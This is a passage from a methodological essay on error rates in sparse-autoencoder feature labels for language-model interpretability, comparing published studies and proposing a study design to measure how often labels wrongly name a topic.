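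A simple random sample would give a more reliable rate than sorting the whole dictionary. At these experts' speed, each person would need four to five hours to judge 200 features and find the causes of failure for half of them. All three could judge the same features, and the Wilson formula would apply to the result.

Kim and colleagues' categories also leave out topical confounding, and their category for missed topics covers the opposite error. In the hedging example, about 14 of the 20 passages shown to an expert would be medical. An expert who noticed the hedges in the other six could reject the label "medical text" for missing a surface pattern, while one who didn't might decide that the feature had no coherent pattern. The label "hedged medical claims" fits no failure category, because it omits nothing and its only fault is the extra word "medical".

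### The measured rates

These studies measure different things, as their denominators show:

| Source | Labels or features tested | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 200 random features of one SAE | No coherent pattern, or an inaccurate label | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| Meng and colleagues | The 45 of these with a coherent pattern | An inaccurate label | 22 of 45 (49%) |
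| Kim and colleagues | All 16,384 features of one SAE | Any category except "well explained" | 49%, 54% and 55%, by expert |
| Li and colleagues | 100 cases where a new label got the lowest rating for similarity to the old one | A poor old label | 43.5% |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* | 100 supposed reasoning features in each main experiment | At least a small response to inserted words | 45% to 90% |
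| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* | 248 features that hardly responded to inserted words | Not judged a genuine reasoning feature | 248 of 248 (100%) |
| McCann | 722 features labeled by hand | The same label as another feature | 593 of 722 (82.1%) |

Averaging these rates would produce a number that doesn't describe any population. Weighting them by their denominators would make the average almost entirely Kim and colleagues' result, even though a classifier made most of their 16,384 judgments. Weighting them equally would count a label that is accurate but not unique as heavily as one that is plainly wrong.

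Several samples were also chosen in ways that favor failures. Li and colleagues looked for poor labels in cases where two labels disagreed completely, so their 43.5% doesn't estimate the rate for Neuronpedia as a whole. The 248 supposed reasoning features had already passed a selection that could have favored other properties. Many labels for McCann's features concern singular and plural words, which makes repeated labels more likely than in a random sample. Other results use denominators other than labels. For example, Karne's miss rates for Serbian are fractions of feature-sentence pairs.

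The two random or complete samples are the easiest to compare, but Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in 77.5% of features, while Kim and colleagues found none in 43% to 46%. Meng and colleagues' SAE had sixteen times as many features and came from a larger, newer model. The judges may also have had different standards, since Kim and colleagues' experts differed mainly in how readily they called a feature incoherent. Having the same people judge random samples from both SAEs would show how much of the difference lies in the features.

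### The share of topical errors

No published study appears to have measured how often a label wrongly names a topic. Li and colleagues describe one clear case, in which a feature active on expressions such as "rather than" and "not" has the Neuronpedia label "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". Their trained model, which takes the feature's direction as input instead of activating text, generated a label about phrases that express comparison or contrast. But they don't report how many of the other poor labels also wrongly named a topic.

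The 22 inaccurate labels that Meng and colleagues found don't show how often topical clustering misleads labels either, because some of the errors may have nothing to do with topic. The 23 accurate labels may also include unnecessary topics, which can't be detected from activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted the output-based labels that were more general, but that count doesn't measure the rate either, because a more general label isn't necessarily a better one.

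A direct study could begin with a random sample of features from a public dictionary. Two people would set aside those without a coherent pattern and mark any topic in the remaining labels. If about 20% of these labels had a topical error, estimating that share to within five percentage points would take

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.20\times 0.80}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

coherent features. At the rate of coherent features that Meng and colleagues found, the initial sample would need about 1,100 features. At Kim and colleagues' rate, 450 would be enough.

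For each label that names a topic, the researchers would then use the four-cell design described earlier, with perhaps 50 passages in each cell. The passages should come from several corpora, with generated text only where natural examples are too rare. People who can't see the activations should check that each passage belongs in its cell.

The result would depend on the feature's activations, so no language model would have to judge the label. For a feature labeled "hedged medical claims", researchers could call "medical" unnecessary if the feature is active on hedged passages outside medicine at least 80% as often as on hedged medical passages. They should choose this threshold in advance and also report the results for 60% and 90%. They should report average activations separately, since some topics affect only how strongly a feature activates.

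A label such as "medical text" is harder to test because it doesn't mention the hedges. The passages would show that the label is wrong, since the feature is inactive on most medical text, but they wouldn't show what the feature responds to. The researchers could look for candidates in the marked tokens, in labels from other corpora and in output-based labels, then test each one in the same way. If a candidate predicted the feature's activity across subjects, they would count the original label as a topical error; otherwise, they should record the cause as unknown.

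The study would also need cases with known answers. The researchers could take labels that had already passed such tests, add an unnecessary topic to some and remove a necessary one from others, then mix them into the sample. The share of planted errors the procedure caught and the share of correct labels it passed would give $q_1$ and $q_0$ for topical errors.
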